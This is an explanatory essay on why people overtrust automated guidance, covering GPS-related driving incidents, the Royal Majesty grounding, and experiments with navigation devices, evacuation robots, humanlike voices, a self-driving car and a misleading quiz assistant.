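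In November another woman drove onto the tracks near Rainier Beach station. *Car gets stuck near Rainier Beach station* (Lenzi, 2026) describes this as the second such incident of the year. A spokesman for the sheriff's office said that she was following her GPS in a new car and did not know the area. KIRO 7's *Driver ends up on Shoreline light rail station plaza* (2026) reported that it was raining, visibility was poor, and she had not realised where she was driving.

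Neither device is likely to have directed its user along a railway. Trains in that part of Seattle run at street level along the middle of a main road, so a driver following an instruction meant for the road could easily end up on the tracks beside it. If that happened, the drivers misunderstood a correct instruction, as the man beside the freeway did, rather than blindly obeying a wrong one.

A navigation display can hide a driver's mistake. Satellite positioning is slightly inaccurate, so navigation software shows the car on the nearest road on its map, a technique called map matching. If a driver turns onto a railway beside the intended road, the screen may still show the car on that road. Lin and colleagues think that map matching probably contributed to three accidents in their collection in which people drove along railway tracks, all in the evening. A driver who feels an odd surface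 under the wheels in the dark may check the screen and be wrongly reassured.

KIRO 7 reported a third incident in the Seattle area. On November 20 an elderly driver became confused and drove onto the plaza of a light-rail station in the suburb of Shoreline. The transit agency did not mention a navigation system. Drivers evidently sometimes mistake a walkway for a road without being misled by a device, so when a driver using one makes the same mistake, the device may not be the cause.

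### The docile driver

In *The Normal Natural Troubles of Driving with GPS* (2012), Barry Brown and Eric Laurier argued that the driver who blindly follows directions is largely a myth. They analysed video recordings of fifteen ordinary journeys and found drivers and passengers interpreting, questioning and sometimes ignoring the device's directions. They wanted designers to stop imagining a "docile driver".

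Their argument rests on how much drivers must work out for themselves to follow an instruction. A driver who only obeyed would not get far, because "turn right" does not specify which opening in the kerb is the turn, whether the turn is legal, or whether to let a lorry pass first. Drivers have to settle these questions by looking at the road. They also have to notice when a direction comes too late, when the map is out of date, or when the device keeps directing them back from a detour they took on purpose.

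Fifteen journeys are enough to show that people commonly do this work, but far too few to show that they always do. If one journey in a million ends with a driver ignoring a barrier because of the directions, a researcher who films fifteen journeys will almost certainly not see a case, while a newspaper search will find mostly such cases. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the accidents are rare failures of a skill that most drivers use every day.

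The comparison also shows which everyday annoyances are dangerous. Brown and Laurier's drivers wanted more choice of routes. Some people in Lin and colleagues' collection, like the couple in Nevada, had a choice and picked a dangerous route because the screen did not show how it differed from the others. Positioning errors and difficulty with deliberate detours bothered drivers in the videos but did not turn up in the accidents.

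Brown and Laurier's objection counts against the idea that overtrusting drivers must be passive. A driver can be actively interpreting the road and still get it wrong by finding a reason to dismiss each thing that conflicts with the directions. The Arizona trucker who got stuck on Fish Creek Bridge had seen several warning signs.

### How courts have divided the blame

Criminal courts have expected drivers to look where they are going. In 2009 magistrates in West Yorkshire convicted a man of careless driving after he followed his navigation system up a steep path near Todmorden and came to a stop against a fence at the edge of a drop. He said the device kept insisting the path was a road.

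American courts have disagreed about whether a map provider must pay damages for an injury. In *Rosenberg v. Harwood*, a pedestrian sued both Google and the driver who hit her. Google's walking directions had taken her along a Utah highway that had no sidewalk. In 2011 a state trial court dismissed her claim against Google, holding that the company owed her no duty of care.

Courts have been stricter with the makers of aviation charts. In several cases in the 1980s, federal appeals courts treated a mass-produced chart for landing aircraft as a product, so its publisher could be liable for a defect even if nobody proved carelessness. But in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), one of those courts declined to apply this rule to a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had eaten a poisonous species. The judges compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one.

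A navigation system publishes information about the world, as the encyclopedia does, but people use it while moving and cannot easily check it, which makes it more like the compass. A lawsuit filed in North Carolina in 2023 concerned a man who had died the year before when he followed Google's directions at night onto a bridge that had collapsed in 2013. His family alleged that people had told Google about the missing bridge, and they also sued companies that they held responsible for the site. State troopers had found no barriers or warning signs there. If these facts are correct, the driver had no evidence to weigh against the directions, and his death is not an example of overtrust, however strong the legal case against the companies may be.

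### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) established almost hour by hour what the officers saw and thought, and published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). News reports about drivers rarely include such detail, even for the last minutes before an accident.

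Shortly before 1 p.m. the day before, about 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable between the GPS receiver and its antenna came loose at the connector. The cable lay unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where somebody could have tripped over it, though the investigators could not tell whether anybody had. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading, and speed. This method did not account for wind or current. For more than 33 hours, a steady wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a nautical mile an hour, too slowly for anybody to feel.

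The receiver gave a warning by chirping like a wristwatch alarm for one second. It then displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning it had no satellite solution, in letters much smaller than the position. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

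The autopilot did not detect the failure because two manufacturers had made different assumptions about how the receiver would report it. Raytheon, which built the receiver, had designed it to mark its data as invalid whenever it was using dead reckoning. STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop sending, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. The autopilot therefore accepted the dead-reckoning estimates as satellite positions and steered by them.

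#### Checks that could not fail

The officers had checks on the GPS, but the two they relied on most were useless in this situation. The autopilot continuously calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if that differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed data, so they would match however far the ship drifted.

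The captain also required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the paper chart had the same error as the electronic map.

A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and showed the ship's true position at the time of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two systems, since doing so should have revealed the error. The depth sounder had an alarm that was normally set to go off when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still set to 0, the setting for use in port. At the usual setting, it might have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

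The officers' experience with earlier GPS failures probably made matters worse. The signal had sometimes failed for a few minutes, making the electronic map jump about and usually setting off the autopilot's alarm. The officers had learned to recognise a failure by these signs. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm silent, so they saw no reason to suspect a failure. They had also seen "DR" and "SOL" so often during the earlier failures that they may have stopped paying attention to them.

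#### Signs explained away

On the last evening, signs that the ship was off course began to appear outside the ship. The captain wanted to know when his officers sighted the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and he asked the chief officer about it three times. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he thought he didn't need to confirm it because the display showed the ship on course. He told the captain that they had passed the buoy. The radar target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes.

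This was the most excusable of the mistakes. The radar and the GPS seemed to agree because a buoy happened to be where the chief officer expected one. But he did not tell the captain, or the second officer who relieved him at 8 p.m., that he had identified the buoy by radar alone.

The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier. At about 8:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and shortly afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights to port. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, and ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing further. He then failed to find the next buoy by eye or on the radar. When the captain asked whether he had seen it, he said he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

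Shortly after 10 p.m. a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again acknowledged the report without acting on it, and the ship sailed through the patch. At about 10:20 it swerved unexpectedly. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could carry out the captain's order to turn.

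The second officer's explanation for the missing buoy was reasonable, because radar does sometimes miss a buoy. But he judged each sign separately against the display when he should have considered them together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds were 1,000 to 1 that the display was right before anything odd happened. Suppose also that missing the buoy was 20 times as likely if the ship was off course as if it was on course, and that seeing strange red lights was 50 times as likely. The missing buoy alone would leave the odds at 50 to 1 in favour of the display, and the lights alone would leave them at 20 to 1. An officer who considers each sign and then forgets it will trust the display both times. But if the signs are independent, their effects multiply. Before anybody had seen white water, the two signs together would have cut the odds by a factor of 1,000, making the display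 as likely to be wrong as right.

Even a one-in-fifty chance that the display was wrong would have been ample reason to check it, since he could lose the ship and the check would have taken only a moment. Increasing the radar's range from 6 miles to 12 would have shown him an island where there should have been open sea.

The NTSB found that the probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automated equipment, the second officer's failure to act on the signs, the cruise line's inadequate training, and defects in the design of the system and the procedures for using it. It described the officers as "sailing the map display". Much of this was automation bias, mostly errors of omission.

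#### No voice on the bridge

The equipment had no face, spoken voice or other human feature. It displayed information as a map, rows of figures and a few small letters. The investigators said the officers trusted the system because it had been accurate for three and a half years, its map looked convincing, and they relied on an alarm that had worked before. The officers could have trusted it for all of these reasons without seeing a mind in the machine.

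When the officers described their decisions, they talked about the ship's track and the position on the screen, not about what the system might know or intend. An officer may still have privately thought of the system as clever, and the investigators were not studying anthropomorphism. The grounding shows that experienced professionals can overtrust a machine without any humanlike cue to encourage them, but it leaves open whether a voice would have made them trust it more. The harmful mistake was about how the equipment worked. The officers counted on an alarm to sound if the GPS failed, and probably did not know that it would stay silent if the receiver fell back on dead reckoning.

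## Experiments in which the directions were wrong

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* followed a wrong position until the ship ran aground, but nobody counts the crews who notice a failed receiver and sail on safely. News reports similarly leave out the drivers who ignore wrong directions. In experiments, researchers decide when the directions will be wrong, so they can count everyone who receives them, including the people who don't follow them.

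### Drivers who know the city

In the 1990s, American highway engineers wanted to know how accurate traffic information had to be before drivers would use it. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz tested 48 drivers who knew Seattle, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) gives their full results. Each driver sat in front of two screens, one playing film of the road ahead and the other showing a map. Drivers used the map to ask whether traffic on a stretch of road was light or heavy, and then to choose where to go next. Every trip had seven stretches. Drivers started each trip with a possible bonus of $15, lost a little of it for each poorly chosen stretch, and lost half of what remained whenever they ran into heavy traffic.

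Every traffic report was right on the first two trips. On the last two, some drivers got reports that were right for five of the seven stretches (71%), and the others got reports that were right for only three (43%). Everybody drove in both Seattle and an invented "New City", which used Seattle's road network rotated 90 degrees on the map and film from elsewhere in the region.

Drivers kept using the system when 71% of its traffic reports were right. When only 43% were right, they came to trust it less than they trusted themselves. They were right to, because choosing between "light" and "heavy" by coin toss would be right about half the time.

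On the first two trips, drivers made the opposite kind of mistake. Although the reports were perfect, drivers lost an average of $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. They asked for about as much information in both cities, so they must have used it less well in Seattle. Drivers who relied on their knowledge of Seattle to overrule a perfect report could only lose money. Kantowitz and colleagues suspected that drivers were blending the reports with their own memories of the city's traffic.

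A wrong report lowered drivers' trust, and later correct ones restored it, though not always fully. Trust was about the same whether the mistake had led the driver into a jam or had only warned of a jam that wasn't there. Drivers asked more questions on trips with wrong reports, an average of 35 compared with 27. The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Reaction To Unreliable Traffic Information* (1995) summarizes an earlier experiment on the same simulator, in which each question cost ten cents. Drivers spent as much on information that was 77% accurate as on information that was always right. Evidently, people can lose trust in a source and still consult it just as much, at least when they have no other source.

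Drivers on real roads were more selective about following advice. Bonsall and Joint (1991) reported in *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice* on questionnaires from drivers who had tried LISB, an early guidance system, in Berlin. The drivers were committed to the trial but used the equipment less as time went on. On regular journeys they often ignored its advice because they thought its routes were poor. They used it much more, and thought better of it, when looking for a new destination or driving in an unfamiliar area.

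The questionnaires don't show whether the Berlin drivers were right about the routes or merely attached to their own, but Bonsall and Joint also analysed choices that people made in a route guidance simulator. People were more likely to take advice that was objectively better. They were also more likely to take it if earlier advice had been reliable, or if the suggested road pointed towards the destination, was free of congestion or was being used by other drivers. These are sensible criteria, but a bad route can meet all of them. The dirt track that looks like a shortcut on the map, for example, points towards the destination and has no traffic on it.

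Drivers still overrule navigation apps, even though the apps have improved greatly since 1991. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan. The drivers kept to the app's route the whole way on only 12 of those trips. They tended to take the recommended route when a trip was urgent, but on daily commutes they mostly took their own and left the app running. Some distrusted unfamiliar roads, and others thought the app lacked local knowledge. The drivers knew they were being studied, which may have made them more independent than usual, and leaving the app's route was not always the better decision.

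### A GPS, a stranger and a friend

Unlike these studies, *Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes* (2019) compared a machine's directions with a person's, in three experiments with 53, 52 and 52 students. Each student learned six simulated routes, three with six intersections and three with ten, by travelling each one three times while an experimenter told them where to turn. Most then said they knew the way. They travelled the route again, this time with directions that were sometimes wrong.

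In the first experiment, the directions came from a simulated GPS, which was wrong at half of the intersections. In the second, students heard recorded directions that they believed came from an earlier participant, a stranger. In the third, the recorded voice belonged to a friend. The stranger and the friend gave directions at only half of the intersections, so the researchers could also see how well students did unaided.

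The table gives the share of correct turns among students who did not find out whether they had turned the right way.

| Source of directions | When the directions were right | When they were wrong | With no directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 87% | 52% | not tested |
| Stranger | 72% | 64% | 83% |
| Friend | 88% | 73% | 82% |

Wrong directions misled people most when they came from the GPS. If the students in the first experiment would also have got about 82% of turns right on their own, wrong directions from the GPS caused errors on roughly 37% of the turns they would otherwise have got right. The same calculation gives about 23% for the stranger and 11% for the friend. These figures are rough because they assume that wrong directions never led anybody to the right turn by accident.

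Following this GPS was a bad policy. It was wrong at 50 of every 100 intersections, and a student with 82% accuracy would have known the right turn at 41 of those. The student would have been wrong at 9 of the 50 where the GPS was right. So when the two disagreed, the GPS was right at most 18% of the time. But the students did not know this. They were presumably used to GPS devices that were nearly always right, and they were comparing this one with their memory of up to ten turns on roads that looked almost the same. Someone who expected the GPS to be right 95% of the time would have been sensible to defer to it at first. The students did notice that something was wrong, since they took longer to choose when the GPS was wrong (about 0.91 seconds, against 0.76 when it was right).

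It is unclear whether the students gave the GPS special authority. They did significantly worse with wrong directions from the GPS than with wrong directions from a friend, but the difference between the GPS and the stranger was not statistically reliable. They may simply have been wary of the stranger, since they made more mistakes when he gave correct directions than when they heard nothing. They also took longer over each turn when the directions came from a friend, so they may have thought harder about the friend's directions, and not just trusted the GPS more.

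The comparison is also uneven. The students believed that the stranger and the friend had learned the routes the same way they had, whereas people expect a GPS to have a map. It would have been fairer to compare the GPS with a taxi driver. The GPS also showed its directions on the screen at every intersection, while the human directions were spoken and came at only half of them. If a human voice were enough to make people obey, the students should have followed the two recordings more than the GPS, but only an experiment that changes just the voice can test that properly.

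Half of the students in each experiment saw the correct turn after each choice. For them, the effect of wrong directions disappeared, whatever the source. With the GPS, they got about 70% of turns right whether its directions were right or wrong. They had apparently stopped listening to it, so they also lost the benefit of its correct directions.

On real roads, a navigation device's advice conflicts more often with a sign than with a friend's advice. In *Effect of multiple traffic information sources on route choice* (Imants, Theeuwes and colleagues, 2021), 24 experienced drivers each made 27 short trips in a simulator at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Each trip ended at a motorway junction, where the driver chose between a usual route and an alternative, imagining that they had to be at work by nine. An electronic sign above the road gave the expected travel times for both routes,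 and a navigation device advised drivers to continue or divert. On the trips where the sign and the device conflicted, the sign showed the alternative as five minutes faster, but the device advised drivers to stay on the usual route.

Most drivers followed the sign, although the researchers had expected them to favour the device. Drivers took the alternative route about as often when the device disagreed with the sign as when it agreed. The device made a difference only when the sign gave equal times for both routes. In that case, some drivers diverted because the device advised it. Drivers rated their trust in the two sources about equally, so their ratings, like those of the forecasts in Dietvorst's study, would not have shown which one they would follow.

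The drivers did not automatically follow the device on the dashboard, but this does not show that people will trust their own eyes over a machine. The sign was an automatic system too, so the drivers were choosing between two machines, one of which let them compare the travel times for themselves. Neither source was shown to be wrong, because the trips stopped just past the junction and nobody learned when they would have arrived. The sample was also narrow, with 20 men among the 24 drivers and an average age of 59.

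### The robot in the staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, used a building full of artificial smoke to test whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers, most of them students, followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly, for instance by entering the wrong room and going round in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

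With the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 it had guided badly a few minutes before.

With a group of only 13, the result is good evidence that most people in this situation would follow the robot, but weak evidence that everybody would. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after such a performance, about one group of 13 in eighteen would contain nobody who refused.

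Another 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-up tests. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, it made an obvious error during the fire, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers in all the tests followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. All 26 in the main experiment had followed it, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-up tests did.

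According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers could stop people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency. Even then, most of the people it directed to the dark room did not go back out the way they had come in. However, some of them may have been waiting beside the robot rather than following its instructions to enter the room.

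The follow-up tests are better evidence of overtrust than the main experiment, although they involved fewer people. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit at the back, and there was smoke in the hallway participants had come in through, so leaving by the back was reasonable. Also, a robot getting lost on the way to a conference room is only moderate evidence that its directions to a fire exit will be wrong. Pointing to a dark, blocked room is much stronger evidence, because anyone can see that the room isn't a way out.

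### Other reasons to follow the robot

Participants may have felt safe because they knew that a university was unlikely to expose them to a real fire in an experiment. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers raised this possibility, and also wondered whether participants were being polite or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the study. Participants had already followed it to the conference room because the researchers asked them to. If they felt safe, they saw no risk in following the robot, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with their lives at stake.

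This problem is hard to solve. Wagner (2021), who worked on the Georgia Tech experiment, explains in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that a staged emergency has to convince people that they may be in danger without causing a panic in which they get hurt. It also has to satisfy an ethics board. On a campus, word that the fire is fake can spread quickly. Wagner therefore sees a place for simulations, but says that physical experiments have confirmed their results only some of the time.

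The robot also had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and the sign lit up during the fire. Several people mentioned the sign when the researchers asked why they had followed the robot. A label like that, on a robot in a large institution's building, suggests that somebody responsible has tested the robot and given it the job. People follow an illuminated exit sign for the same reason, without thinking that the sign knows where the fire is. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look authoritative, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, so that people will follow them to safety.

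In the university's announcement, Wagner suggested that people think such robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. This explanation may be correct, and it would mean that people attributed intelligence to the robot. But they may instead have trusted the institution or wanted to be good participants, and the number who followed the robot is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

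Despite the Monitor's headline, nobody in the experiment had a human rescuer to follow, so it cannot show that people defer to a robot more than to a human guide. All 26 participants might also have followed a person in a fire warden's jacket who had got lost on the way to the conference room.

In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) tested robot guides with and without a simulated crowd, the nearest thing to a human rival. They recruited 480 people online to move through a virtual office. A robot guided them to a meeting room, either directly or after an obvious detour in a figure of eight. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. One robot led some participants to an exit on the right, while a series of stationary robots pointed others to it. Half of the participants also saw a crowd running to the left. The two exits were equally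 far away, and neither was visible from the start.

| What the robot did | Followed it, no crowd | Followed it, crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Led the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way, after a mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Pointed, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Pointed, after a mistake | 19% | 3% |

With about 60 people in each group, the drop from 75% to 60% could be chance, but the drop from 45% to 12% is too large for that. Few people followed a robot that had made a mistake when a crowd was running the other way. A crowd is not a fair substitute for a single human guide, because many people running in one direction may know more between them than one person does. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that robots have an authority over people that other people lack.

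Nayyar, Paik and colleagues ran a later physical test at Penn State, described in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), and again found that most people will follow a robot that has done nothing wrong. The robot led 14 people directly to a room, and smoke alarms went off four minutes after they sat down. Twelve of them followed it to an exit that was farther away than the one they knew. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, states that the earlier work "definitely demonstrated" a tendency to overtrust evacuation robots, but adds that many factors remain unexplored. "Definitely" is too strong, because an ordinary wish to cooperate with the experimenters could explain much of why people followed the robots.

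### Familiarity, feedback and urgency

Drivers in Seattle, Berlin and Manila relied less on directions where they knew the roads. The students followed a wrong GPS along routes they had learned, but three trips along nearly identical roads had taught them only a list of turns. A commuter has taken the usual route hundreds of times and also knows which junction jams at half past eight. Many of the students told the researchers that they had little confidence in their sense of direction, although they did well when they had to find their own way. Confidence in one's own knowledge may therefore protect people from bad directions more than the knowledge itself does. It also keeps them from following good directions, at a cost of $1.67 a trip for the Seattle drivers.

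Feedback quickly made people rely less on wrong directions when it concerned the same task. Students who saw the correct turn after every choice stopped being misled, and the drivers in Kantowitz's simulator lost trust in the reports once they saw the traffic. In the staged fire, participants already had feedback on how well the robot could find a conference room. Their first feedback on whether it could find an exit came when it pointed at a dark room, and some of them then stopped following it. Drivers on a real road may get their feedback too late, because a wrong turn onto a dirt track can look fine for the first 20 kilometres.

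The evidence on urgency is the weakest. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people may trust a faulty robot more when they feel in danger, perhaps because they shift responsibility for a frightening decision onto it. That would explain why a robot's earlier mistakes made people less willing to follow it in simulations but not in the staged fire. It also fits the drivers who took the app's route when they were in a hurry. But the staged fire also differed from the simulations in having a physical robot, real corridors and participants who had met the researchers. The countdown in the virtual office created urgency too. To find out how much the fire mattered, researchers would have to repeat the experiment, including the robot's earlier mistake, without the alarm or smoke.

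## Whether a humanlike voice, name or body makes people follow a machine

The staged fire does not show whether people followed the guide robot because of its pointing arms, since the robot also had an official-looking sign on its side and nobody repeated the fire with a plainer robot. To find out whether humanlike features make people follow a machine, researchers have to give the same advice through machines that differ only in how human they seem. Some of that advice has to be wrong, because people who follow good advice may be trusting the machine appropriately.

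### How drivers talk to a satnav

Drivers often speak to a navigation device as if there were somebody inside it. Large and Burnett, in *Life on the Road* (2018), surveyed 285 British drivers and recorded 14 people on car journeys, including a business trip, a shopping trip and two family holidays. In the survey, drivers admitted to only a little of this behaviour. Sixty-six said they would give their device a name, such as "Bossy Betty" or "Sat Nag", but most said they would not praise it for doing well. There was much more of it in the thirteen hours of recordings, in which people said goodbye to the device, apologised to it for stopping for a rest and scolded it for nagging them. Nobody else in the car seemed to find this odd.

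These remarks attribute different things to the device. "It still thinks we're in Beeston" attributes intelligence, but McCarthy would probably have approved, because everyone in the car learns from it that the device has the wrong position and may give the wrong directions. "She hates it when you come off at the services" attributes a feeling, and may just be a joke about repeated instructions to rejoin the motorway. Another speaker thought the device had "obviously heard what I said", because it now gave the direction the speaker had wanted all along. Large and Burnett, who made these recordings in 2010, point out that such remarks credited the devices with far more awareness than they had. A driver who seriously believed the device was listening might also expect it to notice a flooded road.

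Large and Burnett suspect that a human voice leads drivers to expect intelligence from the device, and that this may explain some of the accidents in which drivers followed bad directions. They can't test this with the recordings, because all the devices spoke. They also ask whether the drivers meant what they said, since people say that a computer is "thinking" without holding any theory about its mind. A human voice does not always win trust either. One participant had tried an "extremely posh" female voice and did not feel able to believe it.

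In the survey, the drivers who had used a satnav longest trusted it most. They may have grown fond of the voice, but they had also received mostly correct directions for longer.

### Two voices and a road sign

In Large and Burnett's *Drivers' preferences and emotional responses to satellite navigation voices* (2013), fifty people rated messages from 12 satnav voices and readily gave the voices personalities. Large and Burnett (2014), in *The effect of different navigation voices on trust and attention*, tested whether such impressions affect what drivers do. Twenty-nine experienced drivers spent about an hour in a simulator with one of two male voices then on sale. People in an earlier survey had judged one voice trustworthy and the other less so. Both voices gave directions with equivalent wording.

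Near the end of the route, the road signs pointed left to the destination, but the device directed drivers to the right. Twenty-two of the 29 drivers followed the device, and most of those 22 had the high-trust voice. If the two groups were about equal in size, at most 15 drivers had that voice, so at least seven of the 22 had the low-trust voice, which is at least half of that group. The high-trust voice may have persuaded a few more people, but drivers were also willing to follow a voice that sounded untrustworthy.

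According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Trustworthy Is The Voice of Your GPS?*, eight of the drivers who followed the device claimed afterwards that they had not seen the sign, although the researchers had placed it directly in front of them. Among these eight, the drivers who heard the high-trust voice trusted the device more. Large and Burnett worry that a trustworthy voice may make drivers less attentive to the road, but eight people are far too few to establish whether it does.

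If the eight were telling the truth, 14 drivers saw the sign and followed the device anyway, twice as many as followed the sign. In the Dutch simulator experiment, most drivers followed the sign, but that sign gave them a reason to change route by showing travel times. An ordinary direction sign shows only one way to get somewhere, and satnav users know that their device often chooses another. Turning right was therefore not clearly a mistake, and it was certainly less reckless than driving past a barrier.

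The voice did affect how confident drivers felt about their choice. Drivers with the high-trust voice were more confident when they had followed the device, and drivers with the low-trust voice were more confident when they had ignored it. But both voices sounded human, so the experiment did not compare a device that seems like a person with one that doesn't.

### A self-driving car called Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (2014), by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, came closer to that comparison. Waytz and Epley, who had also helped write *On Seeing Human*, predicted that people would trust a machine more if it seemed to have a mind, just as a patient would prefer a thoughtful doctor to a thoughtless one.

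In one study, 100 people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and some had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The rest had the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice that explained its features and what was about to happen. In the plain self-driving car, the experimenter gave these explanations from much the same script. Participants drove for about six minutes, answered questions about the car, and then drove a second course, on which another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers measured how much each person's heart rate rose, and had 42 students watch videos of the participants and rate how startled they looked.

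| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a mind the car seemed to have (0–10) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Stated trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Share of time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The figures for stated trust and calmness are standardised scores, with zero as the average for all participants. The name and voice made the car seem to have more of a mind and made people calmer in the crash. The difference in stated trust between the two self-driving cars was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference was statistically reliable when the researchers combined stated trust and calmness into one score.

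Waytz and colleagues call calmness a behavioural measure of trust, but heart rate doesn't show whether a person has decided to rely on advice. People might be calmer simply because they had spent several minutes with a pleasant voice. Looking away from the road is closer to reliance, since it means leaving the driving to the car. People looked away equally little in both self-driving cars, but they did so little of it in such a short drive that the measure could hardly have revealed a difference.

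The experiment also couldn't show overtrust, because Iris drove well. The other driver caused the crash, which the researchers had designed to be practically impossible to avoid, and only one person, in the ordinary car, avoided it. Trusting a car that drives well is reasonable, and if a friendly voice helps nervous people do so, it may bring their trust closer to the level its driving justifies. To test for overtrust, the researchers would have had to let Iris make a mistake, such as drifting towards a parked lorry, and see whether its passengers took the wheel later than people in the plain car.

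It is also uncertain whether seeing a mind in the car produced the trust. Participants rated the car's mind by scoring how smart it was and how well it could sense its surroundings, foresee events and choose a route. These questions are mostly about intelligence, and they come close to asking whether the car is good at driving, so someone who thinks it is will naturally also trust it to drive. Waytz and colleagues did find statistically that the mind ratings accounted for differences in trust, but their calculation included the ordinary car, which could neither steer itself nor plan anything. Part of the connection therefore exists because people are more willing to hand over control to a car that can drive itself.

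### A quiz assistant that never agreed

For *Trust Me on This One* (2021), Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers had 163 people answer up to 20 general-knowledge questions online. After each question, an assistant gave a hint and participants could change their answer. The assistant gave its hints as text, in a synthetic voice or in the voice of an actor, who sometimes added an "oh" or an "uhm". Participants believed they were dealing with an AI, but the researchers had written all the hints beforehand.

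The assistant never confirmed an answer. When the question was how many rings are on the Olympic flag, for instance, it told participants that the rings stand for the continents and that there are seven continents, which could tempt someone to abandon the correct answer of five. When the question was which planet is third from the sun, the assistant said only that it thought the answer was incorrect, even to people who had chosen Earth.

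In a study by Schreuter and colleagues, people changed 19% of their answers after written hints, 23% after hints in a synthetic voice and 30% after hints in a human voice. Only the difference between written hints and the human voice was statistically reliable, and the data are compatible with a true difference of about one to twenty percentage points. The researchers could not show that the human voice had more influence than the synthetic one. They suggest that people may feel more connected to a human voice. A spoken hint is also harder to skip than a written one, which would give it some advantage even without that connection.

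These percentages measure influence, not overtrust, because the researchers counted every change, whether for better or worse. A participant who thinks that Asia has the most countries is right to reconsider after reading that Africa has 54. The figures are also not quite switch rates, because some hints named no alternative. A person who hears only "I think the answer is incorrect" has to guess which answer the assistant would prefer.

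Participants who said they knew something about AI changed their answers less often. They may have had a better idea of how little a quiz assistant understands, or they may have been surer of the answers. Scores on a questionnaire about how readily people go along with others in everyday life did not predict who would change their answers, so a general habit of giving in apparently does not explain why people took the hints.

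### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a drone warfare simulation after the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images of possible targets for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

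The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and stressed that the decisions were theirs. It disagreed with them in a randomly chosen half of the rounds. Participants did not learn during the simulation which answers were right.

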